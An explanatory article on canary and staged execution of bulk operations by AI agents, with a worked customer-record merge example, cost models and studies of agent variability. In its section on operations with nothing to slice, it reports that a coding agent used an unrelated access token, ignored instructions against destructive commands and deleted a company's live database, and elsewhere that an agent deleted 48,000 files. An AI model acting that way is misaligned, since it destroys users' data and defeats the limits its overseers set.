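# Canary and staged execution of bulk operations by AI agents

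## What it means to stage a bulk operation

Staged execution means applying a large, repetitive change to a small share of the cases first, inspecting the result, and going on to the rest only if the result is good. Software engineers have long released new versions of programs this way, a practice they call canarying. The same method suits an AI agent that, on one instruction, edits thousands of records, sends thousands of messages, or changes files in hundreds of code repositories.

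The programmer Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" from other people before settling on one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is any action that the surrounding program makes available to it, such as a database query or a request to another company's service. The model outputs a request for an action, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next request. The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or meets another stopping condition. Nothing in the loop slows the agent down when a task is large, so an agent that can change one record can change fifty thousand, often by writing a short script and running it once.

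A *bulk operation* is one instruction that the agent carries out on many *items*. An item is the smallest unit that the operation acts on and that can succeed or fail by itself, such as a message, a payment, or a file.

### The running example: 50,000 customer records

A company might keep 50,000 customer records in HubSpot, a customer relationship management system, and tell an agent to merge the duplicates. HubSpot's *Merge two contacts* (2026) describes the request the agent would make. The request contains the ID of the primary record and the ID of the record to merge into it, and returns the combined record. Each item in the operation is therefore a pair of records, and merging 4,000 pairs of duplicates takes 4,000 requests.

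One such merge can affect a contact's data, workflows and syncing, and it can't be undone, according to HubSpot's *Merge records*. The combined record has the activities of both originals. Where their values differ, it generally keeps the primary record's, and it fills any blanks from the secondary record. If only one original was a marketing contact, the combined record becomes one. By default, the combined record gets a new ID and both originals are removed from any automated workflows they were in, though a beta programme changes both of these behaviours. If the secondary contact was syncing with a record in Salesforce, another customer system, the sync stops.

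Suppose the agent merges two records as duplicates when the surname and telephone number match. It will find many real duplicates this way, but it will also merge the records of a mother and daughter who share a landline. If the agent runs through the whole list without stopping, it will do this to every such family in the table before anyone has looked at a record.

Before merging anything in a staged run, the agent searches the table and lists every pair it intends to merge, say 4,000 pairs. This list is the *sampling frame*, the list from which the first test cases will come. The agent should build it carefully, because a pair missing from it has no chance of being tested.

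The next step is to choose a *slice*, which is any subset of the items that the agent will process together. The first slice it processes for real is the *canary*, which here might be 50 pairs. The agent merges these by the same method and with the same permissions as it would use for the others. If the model judged each of the 50 pairs individually and a script then handled the remaining 3,950, the canary would not have tested the script.

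Then a person or a separate program checks whether both purchase histories in each of the 50 combined records belong to one person, and whether the newer address was kept. A *control group* of comparable records that the agent leaves untouched helps distinguish problems caused by the merge from faults elsewhere in the system at the same time.

The *bake time* is the wait between finishing a slice and deciding what to do next, which gives slower consequences time to appear. In this example it should be at least half an hour, because the activities of merged HubSpot records can take up to 30 minutes to sync. A reviewer who checked after two minutes might find incomplete timelines and raise a false alarm.

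If the canary passes, the run continues in *waves*, which are later slices that usually grow in size, for example 200 pairs, then 1,000, then the last 2,750. The agent or a person repeats the check and the wait after each wave. A *promotion* is the decision to start the next wave, and a *gate* is the mechanism that blocks that wave until someone grants the promotion. A gate can be as simple as a script that exits after every slice and needs a person to restart it. If the reviewer finds three merged families among the first 50 pairs, the run stops, the agent gets a stricter matching rule, and the other 3,950 pairs remain unchanged.

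### From coal mines to software

The name "canary" comes from mining, where carbon monoxide, which has no colour or smell, killed men after explosions and fires. Smithsonian magazine's *What Happened to the Canary in the Coal Mine?* traces the idea to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who investigated an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in 1896 and proposed that miners take small, sensitive animals underground. These were mostly mice at first. According to Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’*, Haldane's reports of the 1890s focused on mice, and birds entered his published work only later. A medical column of August 1898, *Progress in State Medicine*, reports that people exploring the Snaefell mine used "Dr. Haldane's mouse test" after carbon monoxide had killed nineteen of a party of thirty men there. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer,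 2018) therefore dates Haldane's proposal at least fifteen years too late, to 1913. By 1911 British law required every mine with at least 100 underground workers to keep two or more small birds, and canaries stayed in British mines until 1986.

The canary metaphor is slightly misleading. A canary protects miners because gas affects it sooner than it affects them. The first fifty pairs of customer records are no more fragile than the other 3,950, unless somebody chose them for being fragile, and they give warning only because the agent processes them first.

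Software engineers borrowed the name "canary" for a cautious way of releasing programs. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes installing the new version on some of the servers, sending a few users to it, and sending more as confidence grows. According to the article, companies had already worked this way for some time, and the practice is also called "phased rollout" or "incremental rollout". Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as "a partial and time-limited deployment of a change in a service", together with its evaluation. The portion that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Davidovič and Beyer write that the change may then be released to everyone or rolled back, or a human may get an alert. Their article describes a Google service that in 2018 evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day,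 including changes to data sets, and answered each request with a pass or a fail.

If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives all the traffic at once, 20% of all requests fail. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, Google calculates that the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, while the canary runs.

### Why changed data is harder than a new release

That last condition, "for as long as the canary lasts", holds for software because the old version is still available. In *Canary Release*, the remedy for a fault is to route users back to the old version until the developers have fixed the new one. Google describes blue/green deployment, which keeps two complete copies of a system and makes going back "a trivial reversal of the router change". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, keeps the old version running for a set time even after all traffic has moved to the new one. An error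 during the canary may annoy a user, but after the rollback their next request goes to the old, working version.

Stopping a merge run does not undo the merges already made. It leaves the table in a *mixed state*, with some items changed (the 50 merged pairs) and others unchanged (the remaining 3,950). HubSpot offers only partial remedies. The combined record lists the IDs of the records that went into it. A user can also delete the second e-mail address from a wrongly merged contact and create a new contact with that address. This is a *compensation*, a second action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In the example, it gives the mother her own record again but leaves her history in her daughter's timeline. HubSpot can also export the values that records held before a merge, but only for merges made in its own data-quality tool within the past 90 days. Merges that an agent makes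 by direct request are not included.

Releases can have this problem too. *Canary Release* warns that database changes need special attention, and suggests making the database support both versions of the program during the transition. The database is a side issue in most releases, but the purpose of a bulk operation on records is to change the data. If the matching rule is wrong, the canary damages real records, so choosing its size also means deciding how many records the company is prepared to repair by hand.

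### Practices that resemble a canary

Several other safeguards have similar names or use some of the same mechanisms. Most of them work well alongside a canary, but none replaces it.

**Dry run or preview.** In a dry run, the agent reports what it would change without changing anything. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate networks and IT systems, treats this as a separate level of authority. An agent may have permission to draft a change without permission to apply it. HubSpot's merge request has no field for a trial run, so the agent would have to build its own preview, a table of all 4,000 pairs with the values that each combined record would have. Unlike a canary, a preview lets a reader check the entire list, or at least notice that it is three times as long as expected, while every record is still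 intact. But it contains only the effects that somebody thought to predict. It takes a real merge to reveal the workflows that stop and the Salesforce connection that breaks. A related technique for software, which Google calls teeing, copies live traffic to a second system and discards that system's responses. It uses real inputs, but if the two systems share something, such as a cache, the copy can distort the measurements.

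**Sandbox test.** A sandbox is a separate copy of the system used for testing. Engineers also call it a staging environment, a term unrelated to staged execution. The agent can merge all 4,000 pairs there, and if it ruins the table, it can start again. A script that crashes at the three-thousandth pair will crash in the sandbox, but a canary of 50 pairs never gets that far. Google warns engineers that their test environments do not match production exactly and that their tests probably leave some situations out, so some defects will get through. Some connections are also too dangerous to copy. In Google's example, artificial requests to a billing system might start charging real customers' credit cards. Testers can leave such paths out, but those paths then go untested. A canary runs on the real table with the real connections, so it can reveal problems that the sandbox does not reproduce.

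An **A/B experiment** and a canary both compare a treated group with an untreated one, but for different purposes. Google describes canarying as "effectively an A/B testing process", while *Canary Release* advises keeping the two apart. An experiment on the customer table would test whether merging does any good, for instance whether customers with a single clean record complain less often. It can take days to tell a small effect from chance. Davidovič and Beyer give the question for Google's canary service as "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" Gross faults show up faster, and a canary release should be over in minutes or hours. An experiment can therefore show that a merge is harmless but pointless, whereas a canary would let that merge through. The canary would catch the merged families after 50 pairs, when an experiment that split the list evenly would already have merged 2,000.

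A **cap on speed or volume** limits how many items an agent may change per hour or per run, regardless of whether the changes are right. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines to have its disks erased. A bug in the query selected every machine in the company's content delivery network, which serves content to users from nearby locations, and the clean-up took two days of manual work. A canary would hardly have helped, because people don't stage an operation they believe affects a single rack, whereas a cap applies whatever the operator believes. One of the paper's example rules allows at most 1% of a certain kind of load balancer per datacenter to be sent for decommissioning in any hour.

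But a cap only slows the agent and doesn't detect errors. At 100 merges an hour, the agent with the bad matching rule would still finish all 4,000 pairs in forty hours and merge every family on the list. Perot and Schulman also describe "automatic braking", which withholds further approvals when recent ones have caused damage. This adds a check on results to the limit on quantity, and comes close to staged execution.

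**Gradual release of a new agent version.** A company that updates its agent may give the new version to a few users first. This tests the model, its instructions or its tools on everything those users ask for, and compares the results with the old version's. It can reveal that the new version has become worse at writing letters, which a merge run would not show. But a version that has worked well for months may still misread one particular table, perhaps because the telephone column holds the local branch's number instead of the customer's. Only a canary of the operation itself would show that, so each new operation needs its own.

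Bilal and colleagues mean this use of canaries when they count canary and rollback rules among the gates that an agent must not be able to bypass before it changes a system. Their survey also found that the evidence on such agents is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosing but much less complete for making changes. The case for staging an agent's own actions therefore still depends heavily on experience with software releases, and on how much of the reasoning behind those releases applies to agents.

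## The argument for staging and its premises

The argument for staged execution is that it is better to discover a faulty operation after fifty items than after four thousand. This argument holds only if six premises are true, and any of them can be false for a given staged run.

1. *The error occurs in the canary.* Suppose the first 50 pairs of customer records happen to include no families who share a landline. All 50 merge correctly, and the reviewer approves a faulty rule.
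2. *Someone or something notices it.* An error that nobody sees does as much damage in four slices as in one. CloudKitchens, a company that processes food orders, used to release software to its three regions one at a time, an hour apart. According to Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, many bad versions still reached the third region undetected.
3. *They notice before promotion.* If the first complaint arrives in the morning and the last wave ran overnight, the company learns what went wrong but still has every merged family to repair.
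4. *The harm to the canary is tolerable.* A few wrong merges are a nuisance, but a single leaked medical file may be a disaster. Google's calculation for software releases covers only the availability of the service, not incidents such as data leaks. Where even one failure is unacceptable, the safeguard has to act before the first item.
5. *The agent treats the remaining items as it treated the canary.* If it rewrites its script between slices, or judges each later pair afresh, the first 50 results are weak evidence about the other 3,950.
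6. *A halt really stops the run.* The agent may already have queued all its requests with a service that keeps working through them. The reviewer then makes the right decision and the damage continues.

The first two premises determine the *detection power*, the probability that a canary reveals an error that is present. If the canary has a 95% chance of containing a wrong merge, and the reviewer has a 95% chance of spotting it, the detection power is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If noticing in time and halting the run are each 95% reliable too, only about 81% of faulty runs stop where they should.

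### What a canary is worth

The simplest case is Google's model of a faulty software release, where a canary with 5% of the traffic reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 1%. The model assumes that the load is even and that engineers take about as long to detect and reverse the fault with a canary as without one. Under these assumptions, the canary cuts failed requests to a twentieth, and it would lose its advantage only if detection took twenty times as long. Detection can take longer, because a 1% error rate for the whole service may look like ordinary background errors. Engineers therefore have to measure the canary separately, where the 20% error rate is obvious.

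In a bulk operation, the damage depends on the number of items processed. Let *N* be the number of items and *n* the size of the canary. Let *p* be the probability that the operation is faulty, *f* the share of items that a faulty operation damages, and *h* the cost of repairing one of them. *D* is the detection power, and *C* is the cost of checking and delay. If the last three premises hold and the reviewer decides in time, the expected losses are:

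Without staging: *p* × *f* × *h* × *N*

With a canary: *p* × *f* × *h* × [*n* + (1 − *D*)(*N* − *n*)] + *C*

A faulty operation always damages the canary items, but it damages the remaining items only if the check misses the fault.

As an illustration with invented but plausible figures, suppose the matching rule for the 4,000 pairs of customer records has a 10% chance of being bad, a bad rule wrongly merges 6% of pairs, and each wrong merge costs $40 to repair. Applied to the whole list, a bad rule causes 240 wrong merges that cost $9,600 to repair, so the expected loss without staging is $960. With a canary of 50 pairs that has a 90% chance of detecting a bad rule, a bad rule causes about 27 wrong merges on average, and the expected loss falls to $107.

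The company must add the cost of the canary itself. An hour of a reviewer's time might cost $60 and the delay $20. If one sound run in ten triggers a false alarm that costs $200 to investigate, that adds $18 on average. The total is about $100, which brings the expected loss with a canary to $207.

An assessment of staging should account for false alarms. KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, describe them as the main operating burden of the automatic checks that Meta runs during software releases. Each false alarm delays the releases queued behind it, and engineers who see too many stop investigating alarms. Meta took a year to reduce its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

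Subtracting one expected loss from the other gives the break-even condition. A canary is worth having when

*C* < *p* × *D* × *f* × *h* × (*N* − *n*)

that is, when checking and waiting cost less than the damage the canary can be expected to prevent among the remaining items. In the example the right-hand side is $853, far above the $100 cost. The canary would still pay for itself if the chance of a bad rule were only 1.2%, or about one in 85.

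By the same arithmetic, a second review after the next 200 pairs, as good and as expensive as the first, would cost more than the further $81 it would save on average. Even $81 is a generous estimate, because it assumes that the second reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. Someone who missed the merged families because they looked only at addresses will probably miss them again. Expensive checks should therefore be used sparingly, but an automatic check that costs a few cents is worth repeating after every wave.

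An average can also hide a small chance of a very large loss. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) starts from a loss budget instead. The company sets the most it is willing to lose and a small probability, δ, of losing more. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the results so far to estimate how much of the budget is left and how harmful the change is. It then picks the largest slice that keeps the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's share of δ. With four stages and a δ of 5%, equal shares are about 1.3% each. Good results lead to bigger slices, and if the budget appears to be exhausted, the next slice is empty.

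The model assumes that treating one item does not affect another, but customer records can violate this assumption. For example, if three records share a telephone number, merging the first two changes the record that the agent will compare with the third.

### The objection from speed

Staging can turn a ten-minute job into an afternoon's work, which is a clear drawback because people use agents for their speed. But the staged run should be compared with the work the agent replaces. At two minutes a merge, a clerk would need 133 hours to merge 4,000 pairs. An agent that pauses three times, each time for half an hour of bake time and an hour of review, finishes in under five hours.

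The clerk would also look at every pair, and might well stop at the first mother and daughter. A script runs too fast for anyone to check each item and step in. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a user's 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 400 a second. Deleting a first slice of 50 files would have taken about a tenth of a second, and the user could then have looked at what was missing before the rest were deleted.

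Delay matters when people are waiting for the result. If the agent is installing a security fix on thousands of machines, every hour of bake time leaves most of them exposed. Li and colleagues similarly argue that delays to useful features add up for a company that releases thousands a year. In such cases *C* is large, so a shorter wait or bigger waves usually make sense.

Some operations don't need a canary. *Verify Risky Changes With Canaries*, a rule written for coding agents, advises against "canary ceremony" for changes whose failures are local and easy to revert. For example, an agent can rename a variable in 300 files on a programmer's own machine without a canary if version control can restore all the files with one command. Repair then takes almost no effort, so the right-hand side of the break-even condition is close to zero. Very short lists don't need a canary either. With 60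 pairs, a canary of 50 leaves only ten to protect, so the reviewer may as well check all 60 in a preview.

### Operations with nothing to slice

Staging by slices saves nothing when an operation has only one item, because the canary is the whole operation and *N* − *n* is zero. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a failure of this kind in April 2026 (on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*).

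*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News article, reports an incident at PocketOS as described by its founder, Jer Crane. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took about nine seconds.

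The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that he had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent the Saturday serving people whose bookings they could no longer see.

In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that one authenticated request deleted the volume. Railway's API carried out the request immediately, although users who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. This was how the API normally worked. When another customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the request "performs an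 immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period".

Crane wrote that the deletion had also destroyed the backups, whereas Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

No canary could have limited this damage, because the request would delete either the whole volume or nothing. An agent is also unlikely to stage what looks like a small repair. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model's answer was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. But a model's explanation after the event is poor evidence of what caused its behaviour.

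An operation like this can sometimes be split into smaller ones, spread over time instead of over items. Before deleting a volume, the agent could disconnect it from the programs that use it and wait. If the volume holds live bookings, customers will complain within minutes, and reconnecting it restores the service. If nothing breaks, the agent can schedule the deletion, and the provider erases the data some days later. Railway has since added this delay to its API, so every deletion there can now be undone for 48 hours. The delay acts as a bake time before the irreversible step, but it protects only data that somebody will miss within two days, which is likely for a booking system and much less likely for an archive that accountants open once a year.

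The agent can split other single operations into separate items. To move a database to a new provider, it can transfer one rental company's records, switch that company over, and check its bookings before moving the next. To replace a password that thirty programs share, it can keep both the old and new passwords working while it converts the programs one by one. It still has to cancel the old password for every program at once, but by then none should depend on it.

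Such a sequence is reliable only if the service enforces it. Crane writes that Cursor's instructions at PocketOS already prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested, but the agent ignored them. Railway's dashboard already had its 48-hour delay, but the agent sent its request by a route that had no delay.

### How often canaries prevent incidents

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate for bulk operations by agents, so all the available figures come from software releases. The best known is an old estimate from the navigation company Waze. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze estimated canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. They don't explain how Waze arrived at the number, and their article promotes a tool for running canaries.

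In newer figures from CloudKitchens, reported by Dauginis and Chen, canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025. That was 82% more than in the previous quarter, while the number of canary releases rose by only 28%, so improvements to the checks probably account for much of the gain. A blocked release would not necessarily have caused an incident, and Dauginis and Chen say only that many of the 1,100 could have harmed users. Meta puts every change to its code and configuration through a mandatory check during release. KL and colleagues write that this prevents a "significant number" of incidents a year, but they don't give the number.

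Slack's *Deploy Safety* measures harm to customers directly. In 2023 the company found that its own changes had triggered 73% of the incidents that customers noticed. By January 2025 the hours of customer impact from such incidents had fallen 90% from their peak in early 2024, with the sharpest drop after Slack introduced automatic rollback. That 90% reflects a whole programme of improvements, and measuring from the worst quarter makes the drop look larger. It also depended on Slack being able to restore the old version, an option that bulk operations on records often lack.

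These figures suggest that a detection power of 90% is optimistic. If Waze's incidents had the same mix of causes as Slack's, preventing a quarter of all incidents would mean catching only about a third of the incidents triggered by changes. This is a rough inference across two companies, but staging the customer merge is still worthwhile at a detection power of one third, since the canary costs $100 and prevents an expected $316 of damage. It breaks even at a detection power of about 11%.

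## What a canary tests when an AI agent does the work

When a software canary passes, the next servers to get the new version run the same program the canary ran. With an AI agent, later items are not guaranteed by default to be handled the way the canary items were. The agent can carry out one instruction in several ways, some of which involve a new decision for every item, so the value of a passed canary depends on which method the agent uses.

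The simplest way is to write a script that handles every item. In the customer merge, the script then treats pairs with the same features the same way. If the canary includes a mother and daughter with a shared landline and the script leaves them separate, it will leave every similar pair separate too. The canary doesn't test kinds of pairs it doesn't contain, and its result holds only while the script stays the same. If the script crashes at the nine-hundredth pair because an earlier merge gave one of the records a new ID, the agent might change it to look up customers by name and continue the run. Nobody has tested the new script, which may merge two different customers named John Smith.

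The agent can also read and judge each pair itself in a single long session. It can then catch details a simple rule would miss, such as a note that a customer's daughter has taken over the account. But a correct decision about one pair no longer guarantees a correct decision about the next. The canary only estimates how often the agent errs, and the estimate may be too low because the canary comes first. A model's context, the text it can take into account at one time, has to hold the whole session. Anthropic warns in its guide to Claude Code that performance degrades as the context fills, and that the model may start "forgetting" earlier instructions. The agent therefore judges the three-thousandth pair under worse conditions than the fiftieth, and by then compaction may have replaced much of its history with a summary.

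A third way is to divide the items among many agents that work in parallel, as Claude Code's `/batch` command does. According to Anthropic, the command researches a codebase, splits a large change into 5 to 30 units and presents a plan. Once the user approves the plan, it starts one agent per unit, and each agent tests its own work and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before accepting. (Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* gives a larger scale, "dozens, hundreds, or more".) The user approves the plan before any unit has run, and the description includes no pause after the first unit. The pull requests still allow staging, because a reviewer can accept one and check it before accepting the others. Merge requests to HubSpot take effect at once, without this chance for review.

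Parallel agents each start with a fresh context, which avoids the long-session problem, but each also interprets the instruction for itself. If one agent handles all 50 canary pairs and twenty others share the remaining 3,950, the canary tests only one of twenty-one interpretations. A better canary would take two or three pairs from each agent's share and have that agent process them.

Scripted work can be less uniform than it looks. For example, Claude Code can write a script that directs many agents, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow. The user can read the script and run it again. The script fixes the instructions and the order of the work, but each agent still makes a fresh judgement about its items.

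An agent that judges each pair separately can do less damage than a script, but its errors can also be harder to detect. A script with the earlier example's bad matching rule wrongly merges 240 of the 4,000 pairs, and a random canary of 50 pairs has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. An agent that gets one family in five wrong makes only 48 bad merges, but the same size of canary has only about a 45% chance of containing any of them.

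### How much an agent varies between runs

Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, had GPT-5.4 screen 1,131 records of research articles twice to find those that might belong in a review of the social meaning of gaze. In March 2026 they gave the model the titles and abstracts in files of about 100 records, with a separate conversation for each file, and later repeated the procedure with the same prompt. The two runs agreed on 1,037 records, or 91.7%, and disagreed on the other 94.

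This is respectable by human standards. The lead reviewer and a team of four student assistants, working from the same manual, agreed on only 72.8% of the records. But a script run twice on the same files would normally produce identical results. If the 8.3% disagreement carried over to the customer merge, two runs would differ on about 330 of the 4,000 pairs. The real figure might well be lower, since recognising a duplicate customer is usually easier than judging whether an abstract concerns the meaning of gaze.

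An agent can behave differently from run to run even with its deliberate randomness turned off. Models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the temperature at zero for every model that allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily steadier. The variation that remains at zero temperature can come from the hardware. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling.

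On longer tasks the variation can be much larger. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) had five agents each attempt 50 professional tasks five times. Depending on the agent, results on 18% to 46% of the tasks varied between pass, partial credit and fail. The researchers also examined public results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands to a computer. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed in at least one of its five runs. Those 68 included 21 of the 43 passes by Claude Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model. These rates do not transfer directly to record-keeping, because a long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake than a single merge decision does. The rates are also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25% of 87 tasks in one set of runs, and on 46% of 50 tasks drawn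 from those 87 in another.

The kind of variation between runs matters as much as its frequency. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks and compared the requests they made. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87, while the details the models filled in, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. Different details did not predict failure in that experiment, because many of them were harmless changes in wording. They are riskier in a HubSpot merge, where an agent that swaps the two record IDs keeps the wrong record's values, perhaps including the old address.

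Clearer instructions help agents work consistently. When Yagubyan's tasks were ambiguous, consistency in the details fell from 0.72 to 0.52, a stronger effect than the choice of model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) also treats ambiguous instructions, randomness and changes of plan as possible sources of unreliability. An instruction to "merge the duplicates" leaves each agent to decide what a duplicate is, but a written definition with examples settles many doubtful cases in advance.

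### Why similar averages can hide different victims

Figalová and her co-authors later confirmed that 316 of the records belonged in the review. The first GPT-5.4 run had kept 261 of them and the repeat 262, but 14 were kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second. Comparing the totals would not reveal that the runs disagreed on these 29 articles.

Repeated runs produce similar totals because errors on borderline items largely cancel out. If an agent has an even chance of wrongly merging each of 100 doubtful pairs of customers, almost every run will make between 40 and 60 wrong merges. But two runs will have only about 25 of those merges in common, so around half the customers harmed in one run would be unaffected in the other. Sediqin and colleagues saw the same cancellation. Averaged over all tasks, each agent's repeated scores were within 0.03 of its recorded ones on a scale from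 0 to 1, even though the results of many individual tasks had changed.

This makes previews less reliable and complaints harder to investigate. If a reviewer approves the agent's table of intended merges and the agent then judges every pair again as it carries them out, some merges will be ones the reviewer never approved, even if their number is exactly as expected. An engineer investigating a complaint may give the agent the mother's and daughter's original records again, see it decide correctly, and wrongly conclude that the fault lies elsewhere.

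The variation can also be useful, because if the agent judges every pair twice before merging anything, a person can review the pairs on which its two judgments differ. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that agents were right on 82–87% of the tasks they handled consistently, but on only 41–65% of those they handled inconsistently. Part of this difference reflects task difficulty, and among the hardest tasks it reversed for three of the four models. Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is right, either. Both GPT-5.4 runs missed the same 40 eligible articles, so comparing the runs would not have flagged any of them.

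### Freezing the procedure

Freezing means keeping everything that affects how the agent treats an item unchanged from before the canary is drawn until the last wave is finished. This covers the exact model version, the prompt, any stored memory, the tools and their permissions, the code, and the list of items.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out such a rule for agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. The agent may not change itself during the canary, because otherwise "the object being monitored is no longer the object that passed". The operator also records a hash of the version under test, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if even one character does. Lonkar has tried the statistical part of the framework only in a simulation, but the rule against changes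 doesn't depend on that simulation, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

In the merge run, the gate can recompute the fingerprint before each wave and compare it with the canary's. If they differ, the remaining items need a new canary. This check would have caught the repaired script that looks customers up by name. It would also have caught 300 records that a colleague imported from another system, if the agent had added them to the list halfway through.

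The fingerprint should also include the number of items in each request. In the gaze study, GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of the eligible articles when it received about 100 records at a time, but only 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. Figalová and colleagues caution that their design cannot prove that batch size caused the difference. Even so, an agent should use the same batch size throughout. If it put each whole wave into one prompt, it would judge 50 pairs together in the canary and 2,750 together in the last wave, so the canary would test a different procedure from the one used in the last wave.

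A fingerprint can miss changes when the model runs on another company's servers, because the customer can record the model's name and version but cannot inspect the model, and the provider may change something without announcing it. Figalová and her co-authors could not rule out such changes between their own runs. As a partial safeguard, the customer can save copies of the canary pairs as they were before the merge and have the agent judge them again before each wave, without acting on the answers. If far more answers change than in earlier repeats, something in the system has probably changed. Even a fixed model with a fixed prompt will vary somewhat, as the runs at temperature zero showed, so only a script without a model applies the same rules to every item.

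One objection is that this removes the flexibility the company wanted from an agent. Customer records are messy, and a script with a rule about surnames and telephone numbers can't interpret a note about a daughter.

But much of the agent's flexibility is useful before the freeze. The agent can study the table, notice that some branches enter their own number in the telephone column, and write a rule for that. It can also leave the clear cases to the script and judge only the doubtful ones, with a separate canary for each method. Thoughtworks' *AI for code migrations* (2025) describes a similar division of labour, in which a team upgrading Microsoft .NET software combined a conventional upgrade pipeline with coding agents and broke the work into small steps that it could verify.

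The agent can also judge all 4,000 pairs in advance and save its decisions, so that a script merges exactly the pairs on the saved list. This keeps the agent's judgement and removes the variation between preview and execution. A reviewer can check a sample of the decisions before any records are merged, and the canary then tests the effects of carrying them out.

Saving decisions in advance doesn't work for a task such as chasing 4,000 overdue invoices by e-mail, where each message depends on the customer's last reply and the agent has to keep judging as it goes. For such a task, a canary gives only an error rate, and the checks have to continue through every wave. Lonkar allows changes but treats each changed version as a new candidate, unless a separate method justifies learning during the run. In the earlier example, each restart costs about $100, which is cheap compared with the damage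 from an untested rule.

### Why a slice used for tuning is no longer a test

For large jobs in Claude Code, Anthropic's guide recommends that the agent list the files to change, for example 2,000 of them, and that a script call Claude once for each file. The user tries the first two or three, refines the prompt according to what goes wrong, and then runs the full set. This is a good way to improve a prompt, but three clean results are weak statistical evidence about 2,000 files. They are even weaker here because the user has adjusted the prompt until those three files came out right.

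Suppose the canary of 50 pairs reveals that the agent merged members of the same family in three cases, all with dates of birth on file. The reviewer adds an instruction never to merge people whose dates of birth differ. The new prompt is bound to handle those three families correctly, but the agent may still merge members of the next family if their dates of birth aren't on file. In Lonkar's terms, a sample used to modify a candidate is no longer fresh for the modified version. With HubSpot, the agent can't repeat the test on the same pairs because it has already merged them. Tuning should therefore happen in a preview or a sandbox.

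Airbnb used a more elaborate version of this routine on a much larger scale. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs*, Covey-Brandt describes how the company had to rewrite nearly 3,500 files of automated tests for its web pages to work with a different testing library. Engineers had estimated that doing this by hand would take a year and a half. They built a pipeline that ran each file through a series of checks, and whenever a check failed, a model tried to repair the file, often several times. The first bulk run completed 75% of the files in four hours.

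That left almost 900 files. The engineers ran the pipeline on all of them to find common problems, picked five to ten files that showed one problem, and changed the prompts and scripts until those files passed. Then they ran the new version on all the remaining files and started again. They called this loop "sample, tune, sweep". After four days, 97% of the files were complete, although the pipeline had retried many of the difficult ones 50 to 100 times. The engineers finished the last hundred or so by hand in another week.

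The samples in this loop helped the engineers find and fix problems, and the sweeps showed how widely each fix worked. Neither was used to decide whether it was safe to continue, as a canary would be. Airbnb could work this way because each file had to pass automatic checks outside the model, and because a bad rewrite of a test file is easy to discard. Its engineers also spent two weeks on code review, according to the slides for Covey-Brandt's talk *AI-Accelerated Migrations*. Later projects relied on similar safeguards. In *We need to talk about migrations with AI*, Gergely covers several of them, including Uber's conversion of 600,000 tests, and notes that engineers designed verification loops for all of them and stayed involved throughout.

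Covey-Brandt's slides also warn that by the end, the migration script is "overfitted for the toughest targets in your migration", meaning that it has adapted so closely to those files that it may perform worse on others. Airbnb set aside each file once it had passed, so the final script never had to process the easy files that an earlier version had completed. Its success with the hardest files is no evidence that it would handle the easy ones. A company that ran the final script on a new collection of 3,500 mostly ordinary files would be using it on a kind of file nobody had tested it on.

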